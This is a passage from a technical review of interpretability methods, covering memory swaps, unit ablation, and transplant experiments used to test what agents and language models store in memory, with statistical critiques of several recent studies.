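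Replacing the model's state with one from the same point in another episode of the same task gives it a normal state with the wrong history. Success still fell to 36.6 percent, so the model depends on facts about the current episode, not just on having a plausible state. This swap may underestimate that dependence, because two episodes of the same task can share the fact that matters, such as the number of repetitions so far. Researchers can test what the state holds by swapping in one whose contents differ in a known way.

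A separate check showed that the model needed training to use its recurrent state as memory. With only the current frame in view, the trained model correctly answered 91.1 percent of questions about past events with its state and 33.7 percent without it. Before this training, it answered 35.7 percent correctly with the state and 31.2 percent without it.

*μVLA* (2026) tests a robot model's memory by replacing it with random noise. The model, which is based on a language model with 7 billion parameters, passes 64 memory vectors from each step to the next. In the RememberColor5 task, the model is shown a coloured cube, then an empty table, and then several cubes from which it must pick the one that matches the first. It succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes with its normal memory, but in only 9 when noise replaced the memory at every step. Noise destroys the contents of the vectors but leaves their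 number unchanged, so the model must have been using the contents.

With its memory frozen at the first value, the robot succeeded 36 times. The colour was already visible in the first frame, which probably explains why freezing did less harm than noise. The first frame is much less useful in a task where the robot has to intercept a moving object, and there freezing reduced the success rate from about 47 percent to 7.

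### Why clearing a memory can exaggerate its importance

These interventions measure how a model performs when a memory it learned to use is disrupted, which can differ from how well a model trained without memory would do. In TakeItBack, another of the tasks in *μVLA*, the robot has to move an object and then return it. Success was 99 percent with the memory intact, 21 percent with noise and zero when the researchers set all the memory vectors to zero. A matching model trained on the same data without memory succeeded in 87 percent of episodes, so having a memory raised success by about 12 percentage points. In RememberColor5, noise and training without memory both gave 9 percent success.

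The exaggeration arises because the model has learned to combine its memory with its current view, so an abnormal memory can disrupt calculations that would have worked from the view alone. Zero is not an empty state for this model either, because its memory starts each episode at learned values.

A memory state can mislead the model even if it is one the model normally encounters. When Park and colleagues cleared the state, what remained probably resembled the start of an episode, so the model may have acted as if it had not yet completed any repetitions. That would explain why clearing cut success on Counting by 51 points, twice the difference between the intact model and the one trained without memory. On Permanence, clearing the state gave almost the same result as training without memory.

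Disturbing a model's memory can greatly reduce its performance even on tasks that do not need memory. In the LIBERO robot tasks, the current view shows everything relevant. On the longest of these tasks, the memoryless model succeeded in 94.5 percent of episodes, and a version of *μVLA* that updated its memory at every step succeeded in 95.8 percent. When that version instead carried out eight actions at a time and updated its memory once per block, its success rate fell to 5.4 percent. The memoryless model also acts in blocks of eight, so the blocks alone cannot explain the drop. The paper attributes it to updating the memory differently in use than in training.

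Training without memory has its own weakness, because it produces a different agent that may find a different strategy. The agent that followed the wall in the maze did almost as well as the one with a recurrent memory. The push showed that the second agent did use its memory, although the similar success rates could suggest otherwise. The outcome can also vary with training details. Versions of *μVLA* trained with error signals passing back through one, two or eight steps scored 40, 93 and 35 percent on RememberColor5, so one trained model per condition is weak evidence.

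A claim about unit 37 concerns an existing agent, so the relevant test is to change that agent's memory. Replacing the memory with one from another episode is better than using zeros or noise because the replacement is the kind of state the agent normally receives. The retrained agent then provides a baseline for how much the task requires memory.

### Removing or replacing one stored note

A text memory makes more precise tests possible. A researcher can delete the entry "took the key at step 12", rerun the agent from the same point and compare its next action. If nothing changes, however, the agent may simply not have read the entry. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, separate the two parts of an entry's effect:

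$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q)\; U_R(m \mid q)$$

Here $U$ is the effect of keeping entry $m$ in the store on the result for a query $q$, $R$ is the set of entries that the software retrieves into the prompt, and $U_R$ is the effect of the entry once it is in the prompt. If the software retrieves an entry 10 percent of the time, and the entry then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, deleting it lowers the success rate by 5 points on average. If the software never retrieves the entry, deleting it has no effect, however useful its contents would have been. For this reason, the usefulness of 54 percent of the necessary entries in one collection of long conversations, and 67 percent in another, could not be measured by changing the store.

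Behnam and Wang solve this by reserving some places in the prompt for entries chosen at random. With 90 queries, two reserved places and 32 entries, each entry appears five or six times, so they can estimate its effect by comparing results with and without it. The AUROC for distinguishing necessary entries from unnecessary ones rose from 0.54, which is close to guessing, to 0.66, which is still weak. They also define removal so that the next-ranked entry fills the empty place, which means a shorter prompt cannot explain a change in the answer.

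Changing an entry's contents is a more specific test than deleting it. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compares a model's answers under three conditions: with no memory, with one entry, and with an altered version of that entry. If $s$ is the score for the answer, the two measures are

$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

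The method keeps an entry if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. The name "stability" is confusing, because a large positive value means the alteration removed the benefit. This can be the desired result in a test of what an entry encodes. Changing "took the key" to "took the lamp" should stop the agent from trying the locked door, while changing it to "picked up the key" should not. If both edits have the same effect, the agent is probably reacting to something other than the recorded fact.

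The method succeeded on 81.6 percent of 87 questions. It scored each entry using the correct answer and used labels to filter out harmful entries, so the result does not show that an agent could select its own memories this way. Needing the correct answer is not a problem for a researcher who already knows it.

Testing entries one at a time can also miss information that is stored more than once. If two entries both record that the agent took the key, adding either to an empty memory helps, but deleting only one from the full memory has no effect. Researchers should therefore test both addition and deletion, and delete related entries together.

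### McNemar's test and a net change of zero

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, studied their system SimpleARM, whose memory holds structured records, such as which cup covers which cube, how many swings the robot has completed, or the order of a route. A fixed rule determines when the system passes a record to the language model's proposed subgoal. They evaluated SimpleARM on the RoboMME tasks and repeated the same 800 episodes with different components changed.

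One change let a language model decide when to read the records. It turned 28 failures into successes and 123 successes into failures, while the other 649 episodes ended the same way as before. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, ignores the unchanged pairs and treats the other 151 as coin tosses, as in the earlier example of the suspected cell. With $b$ episodes made worse and $c$ made better, the test statistic is

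$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(123-28)^2}{151} \approx 59.8$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level, and 59.8 corresponds to a p-value far below one in a trillion. Exact coin-toss probabilities are better for small counts. The success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9.0 to 14.8. Treating the two sets of episodes as unrelated would make the interval about 60 percent wider.

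The same test applies to Park and colleagues' experiments on agent memory. Clearing the memory lost 259 episodes and gained 18, which gives a statistic of about 210. Their other three interventions give values between 116 and 128.

A large test statistic does not show why a change matters. One experiment let the language model decide when to read its records, without removing any. On three counting tasks, the system went from never reading its object records to reading them about 30 times per episode, and irrelevant records sometimes overwrote correct subgoals. Another experiment deleted all route records and had almost the same overall effect, with 116 episodes worse and 24 better. The two p-values are similarly tiny, but only the deletion experiment tests whether the agent needs a stored fact.

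In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues took one planning setting from the environment instead of having the language model choose it. This made 44 episodes worse and 44 better. Although 88 outcomes changed, McNemar's test gives a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1 because it detects only an imbalance between gains and losses. A component that helped in half the episodes and did equal harm in the other half would therefore appear to have no effect.

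The 88 changed outcomes do not show a hidden influence either, because ordinary variation between runs is enough to explain them. Two runs of SimpleARM that should have behaved identically differed in 11.9 percent of their outcomes, compared with 11.0 percent here. Repeating the unchanged agent provides this baseline, but repeating each episode several times under both conditions is better because it can also reveal effects that cancel out in the total. For example, changing the memory might reduce one episode's successes from nine in ten to one in ten and do the reverse in another.

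Pooling different tasks can also hide an effect. Zhang and colleagues disabled a tool that tracks movement between camera frames and tested the system on five tasks. Overall, 26 episodes got worse and 14 got better (exact p of about 0.08). But in the task where cups move after covering the cubes, 14 got worse and only 2 got better (p = 0.004, or 0.02 after correcting for five tasks). In the other four tasks combined, 12 got worse and 12 got better. Another tool that can recover lost objects was unavailable in both conditions, so the result may overstate how much the full system needs the tracker.

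### Tasks that do not need the component

If a record matters because of what it stores, removing it should lower success mainly on tasks that require that information. Zhang and colleagues specified these tasks before calculating the effects. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, after removing each kind of record from SimpleARM.

| Record removed | Tasks that need it | All other tasks |
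|---|---|---|
| Order of a route | −68.0 | −3.4 |
| Number of swings completed | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Object or target shown in a demonstration | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which cup covers which cube, seen during the task | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Which cup covers which cube, seen in a demonstration | −28.0 | −2.1 |

General damage to the robot's control system would not produce this pattern. Letting the language model decide when to read had a less selective effect, lowering scores by 17.2 points on tasks where the system had relevant records and by 3.0 points on the rest.

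Tasks that do not need a component can also reveal differences that the ablation did not cause. SimpleARM stores routes in only two of the 16 tasks, so deleting them cannot affect the other 14, yet the success rate in those 14 fell by 3.4 points, a net loss of 24 episodes. The published totals imply that at most 48 of these episodes got worse and 24 got better, which would be significant on McNemar's test (p < 0.01). Either something else differed between the two sets of runs, such as the computer or session, or the result was an unlikely accident. Subtracting this drift still leaves a loss of about 65 points in the two tasks with routes, so the conclusion stands, but drift of this size would matter a great deal for a component with an effect of 4 points.

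An agent must succeed at a control task often enough for an ablation to noticeably lower its success rate. SimpleARM never succeeded at one of the 16 tasks and succeeded at another only 4 percent of the time, so no ablation could have done much harm on either. Including such tasks as controls makes an effect look more specific than it is.

For the text adventure, the researcher could run the same agent in games where the door is locked and games where it is open, and swap its memory after it takes the key. Suppose the swap lowers success from 85 to 45 percent when the door is locked and from 90 to 80 percent when it is open. Subtracting the 10-point drop from the 40-point drop leaves a loss of 30 points specific to the locked door. The open-door games should be as long and need as many decisions as the locked-door games, so that a disrupted agent has the same chance to fail in both.

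The control is stronger if the component is active in both kinds of task. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed two tools that help the memory keep track of objects. In four tasks where the system later reads the tools' records, successes fell from 147 to 49 out of 200. In four others, where the tools also run but the system never reads their records, successes went from 154 to 157 out of 200. The loss therefore depended on the system reading the records.

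## Experiments that disable particular units

Swapping an agent's whole memory can show that the agent relies on it, but not which unit holds a particular fact. To test a claim about unit 37, a researcher has to disable only that unit and see whether the agent acts as if it had forgotten the key.

### Disabling every unit in turn

The simplest experiments of this kind disable each unit of a small network in turn. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gated memory cells, to predict the next word in French Wikipedia text. These networks were not agents. A French adjective has to match the gender of its noun, so after "la robe avec le sac est" ("the dress with the bag is"), the network should assign a higher probability to the feminine "bleue" than to the masculine "bleu".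 To do this, it has to keep the gender of "robe" in memory while processing the masculine noun "sac".

Each network has 1,300 units. Disabling just a few of them lowered accuracy by more than 40 percent in some sentences where a noun of the other gender intervened, and reduced performance over long distances to near chance. The abstract gives one to five of these critical units per network, while the table of results lists one to three.

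The researchers flagged a unit if its z-score was below −3, meaning that accuracy without it was more than three standard deviations below the average for all the ablations. Crossing this threshold is weak evidence by itself, because if the 1,300 accuracies followed a normal curve, one or two units would cross it by chance in every type of sentence. The size of the drops is much more convincing, as is the emergence of a few such units in all eight networks. The other units serve as matched controls, since disabling almost any of them did little.

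A large drop in performance when a unit is disabled does not show what the unit encodes. In the network the study examines most closely, unit 958, one of the three critical units, appears to follow sentence structure. Its activity separates masculine from feminine nouns less clearly than that of the other two. The network may need it to determine when to store or use the gender. Without recordings of activity, researchers running an ablation study could have labelled it a gender unit.

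The French study extends *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether an English network matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Disabling unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 48.0 percent on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". With 600 sentences, that drop is about 19 standard errors, so it would remain significant even though the sentences reuse a small vocabulary. Disabling the unit had little effect when the subject was singular. Unit 988 showed the reverse pattern, but disabling it made little difference on a mixed set of natural sentences, another case in which pooling hid an effect.

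### What to put in the unit's place

Disabling a unit always means replacing its activation with another. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the value it had on a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any replacement can do harm both by deleting information the model needs and by inserting false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model relied on what the unit contained.

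Unit 37 stays near 0.1 when the agent lacks the key and near 0.9 when it has the key. If the agent is at the locked door with the key, zero ablation sets the unit to 0, close to its usual value without the key. The agent may then resume its search because the unit falsely indicates "no key", not because the information is missing. If the agent has the key at half of all steps, mean ablation sets the unit to 0.5, a value that never occurs in ordinary play, so the rest of the network may respond unpredictably. Resample ablation uses only normal values, but half the time the replacement is also near 0.9 and has almost no effect.

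The reference set also has to include steps with and without the key. If the researcher averages only over steps at which the agent has the key, the mean is 0.9 and the ablation deletes nothing.

A similar problem affects the number units. Unit 988 stores a value when the subject is singular and should stay near zero when it is plural, so setting it to zero changes little in plural sentences. In the French networks, disabling gender units harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default and that the networks encode it more diffusely. Alternatively, an inactive gender unit may represent masculine, in which case setting it to zero gives it the correct value for masculine nouns. Giving the unit its typical feminine value in masculine sentences would test this.

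Zeroing a component can also disrupt the model even when that component is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a transformer write to a common stream of activations, from which later components read. A zero can push those later components outside their normal range. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) suggests that the mean is a better replacement than zero because it is the most general guess about the missing value.

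Li and Janson estimated how much of the harm comes from spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage across all inputs for a task. A constant contains no information about the input, so any additional harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They used GPT-2 small and the same type of sentence as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation and 18 percent of the loss from resample ablation.

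The choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) disabled large groups of components in five language models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. For a single memory unit, trying several replacements is safer. If only replacing the unit's value with zero changes the agent's behaviour, spoofing is a likely explanation.

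### Tracing how an agent writes, manages and reads

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, applied zero ablation to the language models inside agents with a text memory. Their main system, mem0, uses the model in three stages. In the Write stage, the model extracts facts about the user from a conversation. In the Manage stage, it compares each new fact with stored ones and chooses whether to add, update or delete a fact, or do nothing. In the Read stage, it answers a question using the retrieved facts. An error at any stage can produce the same wrong answer. In one example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

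Each stage has its own prompt, which ends just before the first informative word of the output. To study what led the model to predict that word, Mao and colleagues replaced its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with transcoders. A transcoder approximates a layer's output using a few active features out of 163,840. For each stage and model, they traced how features contributed to the prediction in 200 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories.

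They used 70 percent of the cases to find the features that recurred most often, and held out the other 60 cases to test the top ten. In each held-out case, they set those features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the predicted word. As a control, they did the same with five sets of random features that were active in the same layers and at the same token. The causal gap is

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\right|$$

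where each $\overline{\Delta p}$ is an average change in probability. To calculate a bootstrap interval, they drew 60 cases with replacement from the held-out cases, recomputed the gap, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The table gives the gaps for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, with intervals where the paper reports them. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters.

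| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) | 0.259 (0.198 to 0.321) | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.029) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 (0.601 to 0.789) | 0.417 (0.341 to 0.492) | 0.374 (0.264 to 0.484) |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 (0.131 to 0.318) | 0.172 (0.108 to 0.237) | 0.142 (0.085 to 0.200) |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 (0.271 to 0.432) | 0.048 (0.021 to 0.075) | 0.146 (0.094 to 0.198) |
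| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model had a clear gap for Manage but little or none for Write and Read. Those two had clear gaps at 4B. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories but cannot yet reliably extract or use the facts in them. They limit this claim to mem0. With A-MEM, another memory system, the 0.6B model already had a sizeable gap for Write, perhaps because A-MEM requires keywords and tags instead of free sentences.

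The random features are a good control for general damage, and testing on separate cases avoids circular analysis. But the researchers split the cases rather than the questions, so held-out cases may come from the same chat histories as those used to find the features. The intervals also treat the 60 cases as independent.

Comparing the chosen features with random ones cannot show whether the chosen ones are specific to a stage. Li and Subramani found this problem in their study of six tasks, including addition and science questions. For most tasks, disabling the attention heads and feed-forward blocks selected for that task lowered accuracy more than disabling random components of the same number and type. But disabling those selected for a different task lowered it almost as much. The average difference between same-task and different-task components was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending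 on the selection method. For individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues could run the same check by disabling the ten Manage features while the model writes.

### The direction of the effects

Two of the intervals for the 0.6B model extend below zero. The gap is defined as an absolute value, which cannot be negative, so the intervals must describe the signed difference. The sign matters because disabling the Manage features lowered the probability of the predicted word by 0.209, while disabling random features raised it by 0.050. About a fifth of the 0.259 gap therefore comes from the control. Disabling the Write features raised the probability by 0.008, compared with 0.004 for random features.

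The gap of 0.004 for Write is therefore in the opposite direction from what we would expect if these features helped the model write. If positive numbers mean harm, the estimate is −0.004 for Write (interval −0.011 to 0.003) and −0.012 for Read (interval −0.029 to 0.005). Reporting the signed difference would have made the direction obvious.

### What the design can miss

Mao and colleagues traced only cases in which another language model judged the stage's output correct. This keeps errors out of the search for a working mechanism, but it also means the 0.6B model had succeeded at writing in every case behind its near-zero result. Some part of the model must have produced those outputs, so the result cannot mean that it has no mechanism for writing. Models of different sizes also succeed on different cases, and the cases the small model gets right may be easier.

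Disabling only ten features can underestimate a mechanism spread over many. When the researchers disabled 100 Write features instead of ten, the gap rose from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8B model but barely changed in the 4B model. They did not publish this comparison for the 0.6B model, where it would have been most useful because the Write features were scattered over ten layers.

Mao and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed, both while tracing features and while disabling them. If a feature works by directing attention to the right stored fact in the prompt, disabling it with attention fixed will miss that effect. Fixed attention can also exaggerate a feature's importance by preventing later attention layers from compensating for its loss. They therefore define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution through the feed-forward layers they traced.

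Finally, the measured word is only the start of the output. The Write prompt ends with "User", so the next word is usually a verb, which the model may be able to guess without extracting the rest of the fact. Effects on the complete agent were quite different. When the researchers disabled a larger set of Write and Read features while the agent ran from start to finish, the share of facts recalled fell from 90.0 to 24.0 percent in the 8B model. It fell only from 83.8 to 79.4 percent in the 4B model, which had the largest gaps for single words.

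### Shared features and failed stages

In models with 4B parameters or more, the Write and Read features overlap in a cluster near the end of the network. To find out what this cluster contains, Mao and colleagues transplanted ten of its features from one Read prompt into an unrelated one. In the 8B model, this changed the predicted word in 110 of 200 cases. Transplants from Read to Write prompts changed it in 185 cases, and transplants from Write to Read prompts changed it in 20. Transplanting control features from the same layers never changed the predicted word, but it lowered the original word's probability by 12 percentage points in the Read-to-Write transplants.

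The recipient never switched to the donor's answer. Mao and colleagues infer that the features represent how the model is using its context rather than the answer itself. Disruption would also explain the result, because activations from an unrelated prompt may conflict with the rest of the recipient's activations.

Disabling the 4B model's ten Read features lowered the probability of the predicted word by 0.368, but transplanting the shared features from an unrelated prompt lowered it by only about 0.01 and changed no predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of features are not identical, but it suggests that the model needs these features to be active and that they contain little about the particular question. Much of the harm from setting them to zero may therefore have been spoofing.

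Mao and colleagues also used features to identify which stage had failed. They ran the 8B agent on 500 questions and kept 193 clear failures. For each failure, they reran the final Read prompt three times, each time disabling 30 features for a different stage. They attributed the failure to the stage whose features lowered the answer's probability the most when disabled. That stage matched the label in 147 cases (76.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 82). Accuracy was 57.1 percent for the 4B model and 70.4 percent for the 14B model.

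A language model that read the agent's records was right in 73.1 percent of the 193 cases. It made 52 errors, six more than the other method. On an exact McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if the language model was also wrong in all 46 cases that the other method got wrong, which is unlikely. The paper also gives 51.0 percent as the accuracy of always naming the most common stage, but its counts of 76 Write, 38 Manage and 79 Read failures imply 41 percent.

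The diagnosis may be useful, but it is weak evidence about what the features do. If the agent never extracted a fact, the failure occurred in an earlier model call, which the diagnosis does not rerun. It is unclear why disabling Write features while the model reads would reveal that failure.

### What it takes to claim that an effect is absent

A confidence interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that an effect is absent. To support a claim of absence, the researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect too small to matter. The claim passes the test if the whole interval lies inside the margin. At the 5 percent level, the usual test uses a 90 percent interval, so a 95 percent interval is slightly stricter.

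Mao and colleagues set no such margin. They count the gap of 0.048 for Manage in the 14B model as a real effect, so a consistent margin would have to be smaller, perhaps 0.02 in either direction. The interval for Write at 0.6B, from −0.011 to 0.003 (positive numbers mean harm), fits within that margin, but the interval for Read extends beyond it to −0.029. The gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 in the smallest Gemma model have no published intervals, and both are larger than the gap counted as an effect in the 14B model.

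But the 0.02 margin was chosen after the fact. Researchers should set the margin in advance, as with other thresholds, based on the study's purpose. For the text adventure, they might decide that the effect of disabling unit 37 is unimportant if the success rate changes by less than 5 percentage points.

Showing that an effect is absent usually takes far more data than detecting a large one. In the earlier example, 20 pairs of runs were enough to detect a drop of 40 points. Suppose that disabling unit 37 has no effect on average, but the two runs in a pair still end differently 20 percent of the time. The researcher would need about 690 pairs for an 80 percent chance that the whole confidence interval falls within 5 points of zero.

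Even then, the conclusion covers only the intervention tested. The result for Write supports the claim that setting these ten features to zero, with attention fixed, barely changes the probability of the next word, but the 0.6B model could still have a circuit for writing.

### When two units hold the same information

Disabling a unit may have no effect because another unit holds the same information, as with duplicate notes in a text memory. In the English network studied by Lakretz and colleagues, disabling any single unit left agreement almost intact in simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". A classifier given all the units except 776 and 988, the long-range units, could still decode whether the subject was singular. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, explain that the other units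 represent the number of the most recent noun. When no second noun comes between the subject and the verb, these units hold the same information as the long-range units, so the network can do without either group.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

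The table shows the output under different interventions.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B both carry the information and feed into the output, but setting either one to zero changes nothing. Three explanations fit these results equally well: the network uses only A, only B, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation does not show which is correct, because A and B are interchangeable.

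Setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network uses A. The same intervention on B shows that it also uses B. Copying the value from a run in which $X$ is 1 has the same effect, so a transplant can detect a channel that zero ablation misses. Resample ablation would also detect it if 0 and 1 are equally common, because it changes the output in half of the cases where $X$ is 0. These interventions work because they insert false information, although such information makes ablation results hard to interpret in other cases.

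Disabling both units together would reveal the redundancy too, but the researcher would have to know which two to choose. A network of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs, and the information may be in more than two units.

Researchers should change a unit in both directions, because setting it to 1 is not always the better test. If the output were 1 only when both units are 1, setting A to 0 when $X$ is 1 would change the output, but setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 would not.

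In the text adventure, units 37 and 212 might both store "key taken", so that disabling only unit 37 leaves the agent's success rate unchanged. The researcher should then also raise unit 37 to 0.9 while the agent stands at the locked door without the key. If the agent tries to unlock the door more often than it does after an equally large change to a matched control unit, unit 37 can influence that action even though the agent can succeed without it.

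## Transplants in which rival explanations predict different answers

If raising unit 37 to 0.9 makes the agent try to unlock the door, the unit can influence that command, but it is still unclear what the unit stores. It might store the fact "key taken", which the network combines with the observation of a locked door. Or it might store the command "unlock door", which the network computed earlier and now repeats. An ordinary transplant from a run with the key into a run without it gives the same result under both explanations. Researchers can distinguish them by choosing a recipient run in which the stored fact and the stored command lead to different actions.

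Suppose the agent learns at the start of each game which lock the key fits. In the donor run it fits the door, and in the recipient run it fits a chest. In the recipient run, the agent is in a room with both locks but has not found the key. If the transplanted activity has no effect, the agent keeps searching for the key. If unit 37 stores the donor run's command, the agent tries the door. If it stores "key taken", the network combines that with the information that the key fits the chest, and the agent tries the chest.

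### Room, kitchen or hospital

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) applies this design to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters. AFGW is not an agent, but it has to combine facts held in separate memories. Its architecture follows global workspace theory, the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. One module of AFGW reads only facts about who holds each object, and another, the location module, reads only facts about where each person is. The modules exchange messages through a shared channel called the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs to receive something from the module that reads who holds each object.

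In the recipient story, Jeff is in the room and has the football, while Bill is at the hospital. In the donor story, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. He and Wu ran the model on the recipient story but replaced the holder module's message with the one from the donor story. Each of the three explanations predicts a different answer.

| What the location module does with the message | Predicted answer |
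|---|---|
| Ignores it | room |
| Passes on a finished answer contained in it (relay) | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory (recombination) | hospital |

The last answer is a hybrid of the donor's fact about the football and the recipient's fact about Bill. He and Wu selected test cases in which all three answers differ, using only the stories and not the model's outputs.

He and Wu trained four models and tested each on 512 cases. Without any intervention, 9 of the 2,048 outputs (0.4 percent) matched the hybrid answer. After the transplant, 1,990 did (97.2 percent), while 20 matched the donor's answer and 15 the original one. The outputs are not independent, because the models were tested in pairs on the same cases, which came from 32 families of related stories. In an earlier set of four models, they used the family as the unit of analysis. All 32 families had more hybrid answers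 after the transplant than in a control condition, which would happen by chance about once in four billion times.

Those earlier models had less training and gave the hybrid answer in only 61 to 73 percent of cases. They also made more mistakes without any intervention, so those mistakes, rather than a failure to use the message, may explain the lower rate. To test this, He and Wu gave each model the hybrid story directly, with Bill holding the football in the hospital. The model's answer matched its answer after the transplant in 90 to 96 percent of cases, including cases where it made the same mistake both times.

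Relay is unsurprisingly rare in the main models, because their holder module cannot read locations. In four variants, the holder module could read both kinds of fact and send a finished answer, which makes them a harder test. These variants still gave the hybrid answer in 1,991 of 2,048 cases.

He and Wu produced a model that relays the answer by changing its training data. They randomised the location module's records during training, so only the holder module could work out the answer. A control model with the same design trained on intact records. When tested with intact records, the relaying model answered 512 of 512 questions correctly and the control answered 510. With the workspace switched off, they answered only 90 and 119 correctly. An ordinary transplant, in which the donor's answer was also the hybrid answer, made both models give that answer in all 512 cases. When the two answers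 differed, the relaying model always gave the donor's answer and the control always gave the hybrid answer. This last test showed that the models worked differently, which accuracy, ablation and the ordinary transplant had not revealed.

The test also gave the right result in all 4,096 cases from four small reference networks, each designed either to relay or to recombine. In another kind of model, a single module read all the facts and did not need the other modules. Replacing the message in that model changed none of 2,048 answers, as expected if the model does not use the message.

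### Restoring and installing a query

A hybrid answer shows that the location module combines the message with its own memory, but not how. He and Wu suspected that the message changes the module's queries, the vectors it uses to select records from its memory. A message containing Jeff's name, for example, would make the queries match Jeff's record. But the message could also affect the module's internal state directly, so they tested the queries separately.

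The restoration test kept the donor's message but put back the queries from the untouched run. If the original answer returns, the transplant needs the changed queries to have its effect. The installation test kept the original message but inserted the queries that the transplant had produced. If the hybrid answer appears, the changed queries are enough to produce it. The table gives the number of hybrid answers in 2,048 cases.

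| Message | Original queries | Queries produced by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1,990 (installation) |
| Donor's | 9 (restoration) | 1,990 |

Neither test can replace the other. If the answer changed only when both the message and the queries changed, restoration would remove the effect but installation would not reproduce it. If either change alone were enough, installation would reproduce the effect but restoration would not remove it.

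Restoration recovered the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installation matched the transplant's output equally often. In 33 cases the transplant changed nothing, so a test can pass there without showing anything. Excluding those cases, both tests succeeded in 2,013 of 2,015.

Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93 to 97 percent of the transplant's effect in place, which is evidence that restoration did not work merely because any change to the queries disrupts the transplant. He and Wu also used a second donor story in which a third person, Cara, had the football. Installing only the resulting queries produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without intervention. The queries therefore specify whom to look up. But in the model that relays, restoring the location module's queries never brought back the original answer.

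### A channel that ablation almost misses

In the main models, the workspace is the only connection between modules. A component in a large language model is rarely the only connection between other components, so He and Wu built two models with a second route between the location and holder modules. During training, they set the workspace messages to zero in half of the examples, so the models learned to work without them.

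Transplanting a message through the workspace moved 76 answers to the hybrid in one model and 134 in the other, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Restoration and installation both succeeded in 305 of the 309 cases in which the transplant changed the output. Zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6, out of 512, so a researcher who didn't know about the second route could conclude from that test alone that the workspace hardly matters.

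Training had made these models robust to zeros in particular. Replacing the workspace messages with those from unrelated stories reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, much more than zeroing did. As with the duplicate units in the previous section, inserting different information revealed a channel that barely showed up under ablation.

### Four candidate answers

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used a similar design to study hybrid language models, which combine attention with recurrence. They also tested models with attention in every layer. Suppose a prompt says that Alice owns a ball and is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. To answer, the model must first work out the name "Alice". Kale and colleagues call this intermediate name a key, but "clue" is used here to avoid confusion with the key in the text adventure.

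The researchers copied the model's complete state at the last token of the prompt from a donor run to the same layer of a recipient run. In the donor prompt, Alice owns the ball, and her location, the office, is given in row 14 of a list of 17 facts. The recipient prompt is about a pen in the bedroom. In it, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall, with Bob's location given in row 14. The transplant can then favour any of four places.

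| If the transplanted state contains | The transplant favours |
|---|---|
| the donor's finished answer | office |
| the clue "Alice" | garden |
| a pointer to row 14 | kitchen |
| none of these | hall has no advantage |

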